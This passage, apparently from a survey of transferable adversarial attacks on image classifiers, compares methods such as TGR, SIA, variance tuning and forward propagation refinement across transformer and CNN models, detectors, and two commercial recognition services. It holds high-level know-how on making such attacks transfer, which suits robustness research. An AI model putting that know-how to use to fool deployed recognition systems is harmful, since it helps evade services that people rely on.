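| Momentum | 50.9% | 54.9% | 38.2% | 43.9% |
| Full attack of Wei and colleagues | 68.8% | 74.7% | 56.3% | 45.6% |
| TGR | 76.9% | 81.1% | 60.0% | 49.7% |
| Forward propagation refinement | 84.3% | 88.5% | 68.3% | 50.7% |

Ren and colleagues tuned their method's settings separately for each surrogate but left the other methods at their defaults, which favors the new method. Still, it leads TGR by seven points here, and it also did best with the other three surrogates.

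These improvements made little difference against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. It may have misclassified many of the images even before they were attacked. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* counts such errors as successful attacks. In its tests, attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded against an adversarially trained model 39.7% of the time with BIM and 40.6% with momentum, although momentum was nearly twice as successful as BIM against the ViT.

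An attack that transfers well to other models can be less effective against the model used to create it. When CaiT-S was both surrogate and target, the attack of Wei and colleagues fooled it on only 88.2% of images, compared with 98.8% for the plain momentum attack. The true gradient is therefore still better for measuring white-box robust accuracy.

### How much of the gain depends on the architecture

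An attacker can overcome much of a transformer's apparent resistance just by choosing a transformer as the surrogate. In the experiments of Naseer and colleagues, the momentum attack fooled ViT-L on 12.80% of images when they computed it on VGG19 and 57.48% when they computed it on DeiT-B. Their two changes to the attack added another 24 points, so most of the improvement came from switching the surrogate.

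General-purpose attacks also gain a lot from a transformer surrogate. Variance tuning, for example, corrects each gradient using the average gradient at random nearby points, whatever the architecture. In tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, variance tuning from ViT-B/16 had an average success rate of 41.3% on four ordinary CNNs, almost the same as TGR's 42.7%. On the other transformers, TGR reached 70% and variance tuning 62%, so adapting the attack to transformers helped mainly against other transformers. Variance tuning also helps when the surrogate is a CNN. In the 2026 benchmark, adding it to the momentum attack raised the success rate from 14.5% to 31.9% when ResNet-50 was the surrogate and the ViT was the target.

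SIA, which applies random block transformations, did even better in the study by Wang and colleagues. Its attacks made on ViT-B fooled ConViT-B on 51.17% of images, about twice as many as TGR. Ren and colleagues found that their own method beat SIA, although it used one copy of the image per step and SIA used five transformed copies. With ViT-B as the source, SIA fooled their transformer targets on 73.4% of images and the CNNs on 69.1%, while their method reached 84.7% and 83.8%. Combining the two raised the rates to 86.6% and 90.4%. Attacks that use the transformer's structure can therefore save computation and improve general methods, but other attacks can also transfer well.

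The unseen transformers withstood attacks using forward propagation refinement no better than the unseen CNNs did. This comparison is biased against the transformers, because the surrogate was also a transformer. Most of the tests in which transformers seemed resistant had the opposite bias, because their perturbations were generated on CNNs.

### Object detectors and commercial services

Perturbations computed on a transformer classifier can also mislead models that do other tasks. Naseer and colleagues tested DETR, an object detector built around a transformer. Its average precision was 38.5 on ordinary photographs, 19.9 under perturbations from DeiT-B with momentum and random transformations, and 11.1 under the self-ensemble with refined tokens. The self-ensemble with refined tokens made hardly any difference against DINO, a self-supervised ViT that they used to separate objects from the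 background. DINO's overlap score fell from 42.7 to 32.0 under the ordinary attack and to 31.0 under the adapted one.

Ren and colleagues also sent 50 perturbed images to each of two commercial recognition services, which had both classified the original photographs correctly. Forward propagation refinement fooled Baidu's service on 43 images and Aliyun's on 40. Both rival methods they tried fooled the services less often, but with so few images, a lead of two or three could be due to chance.
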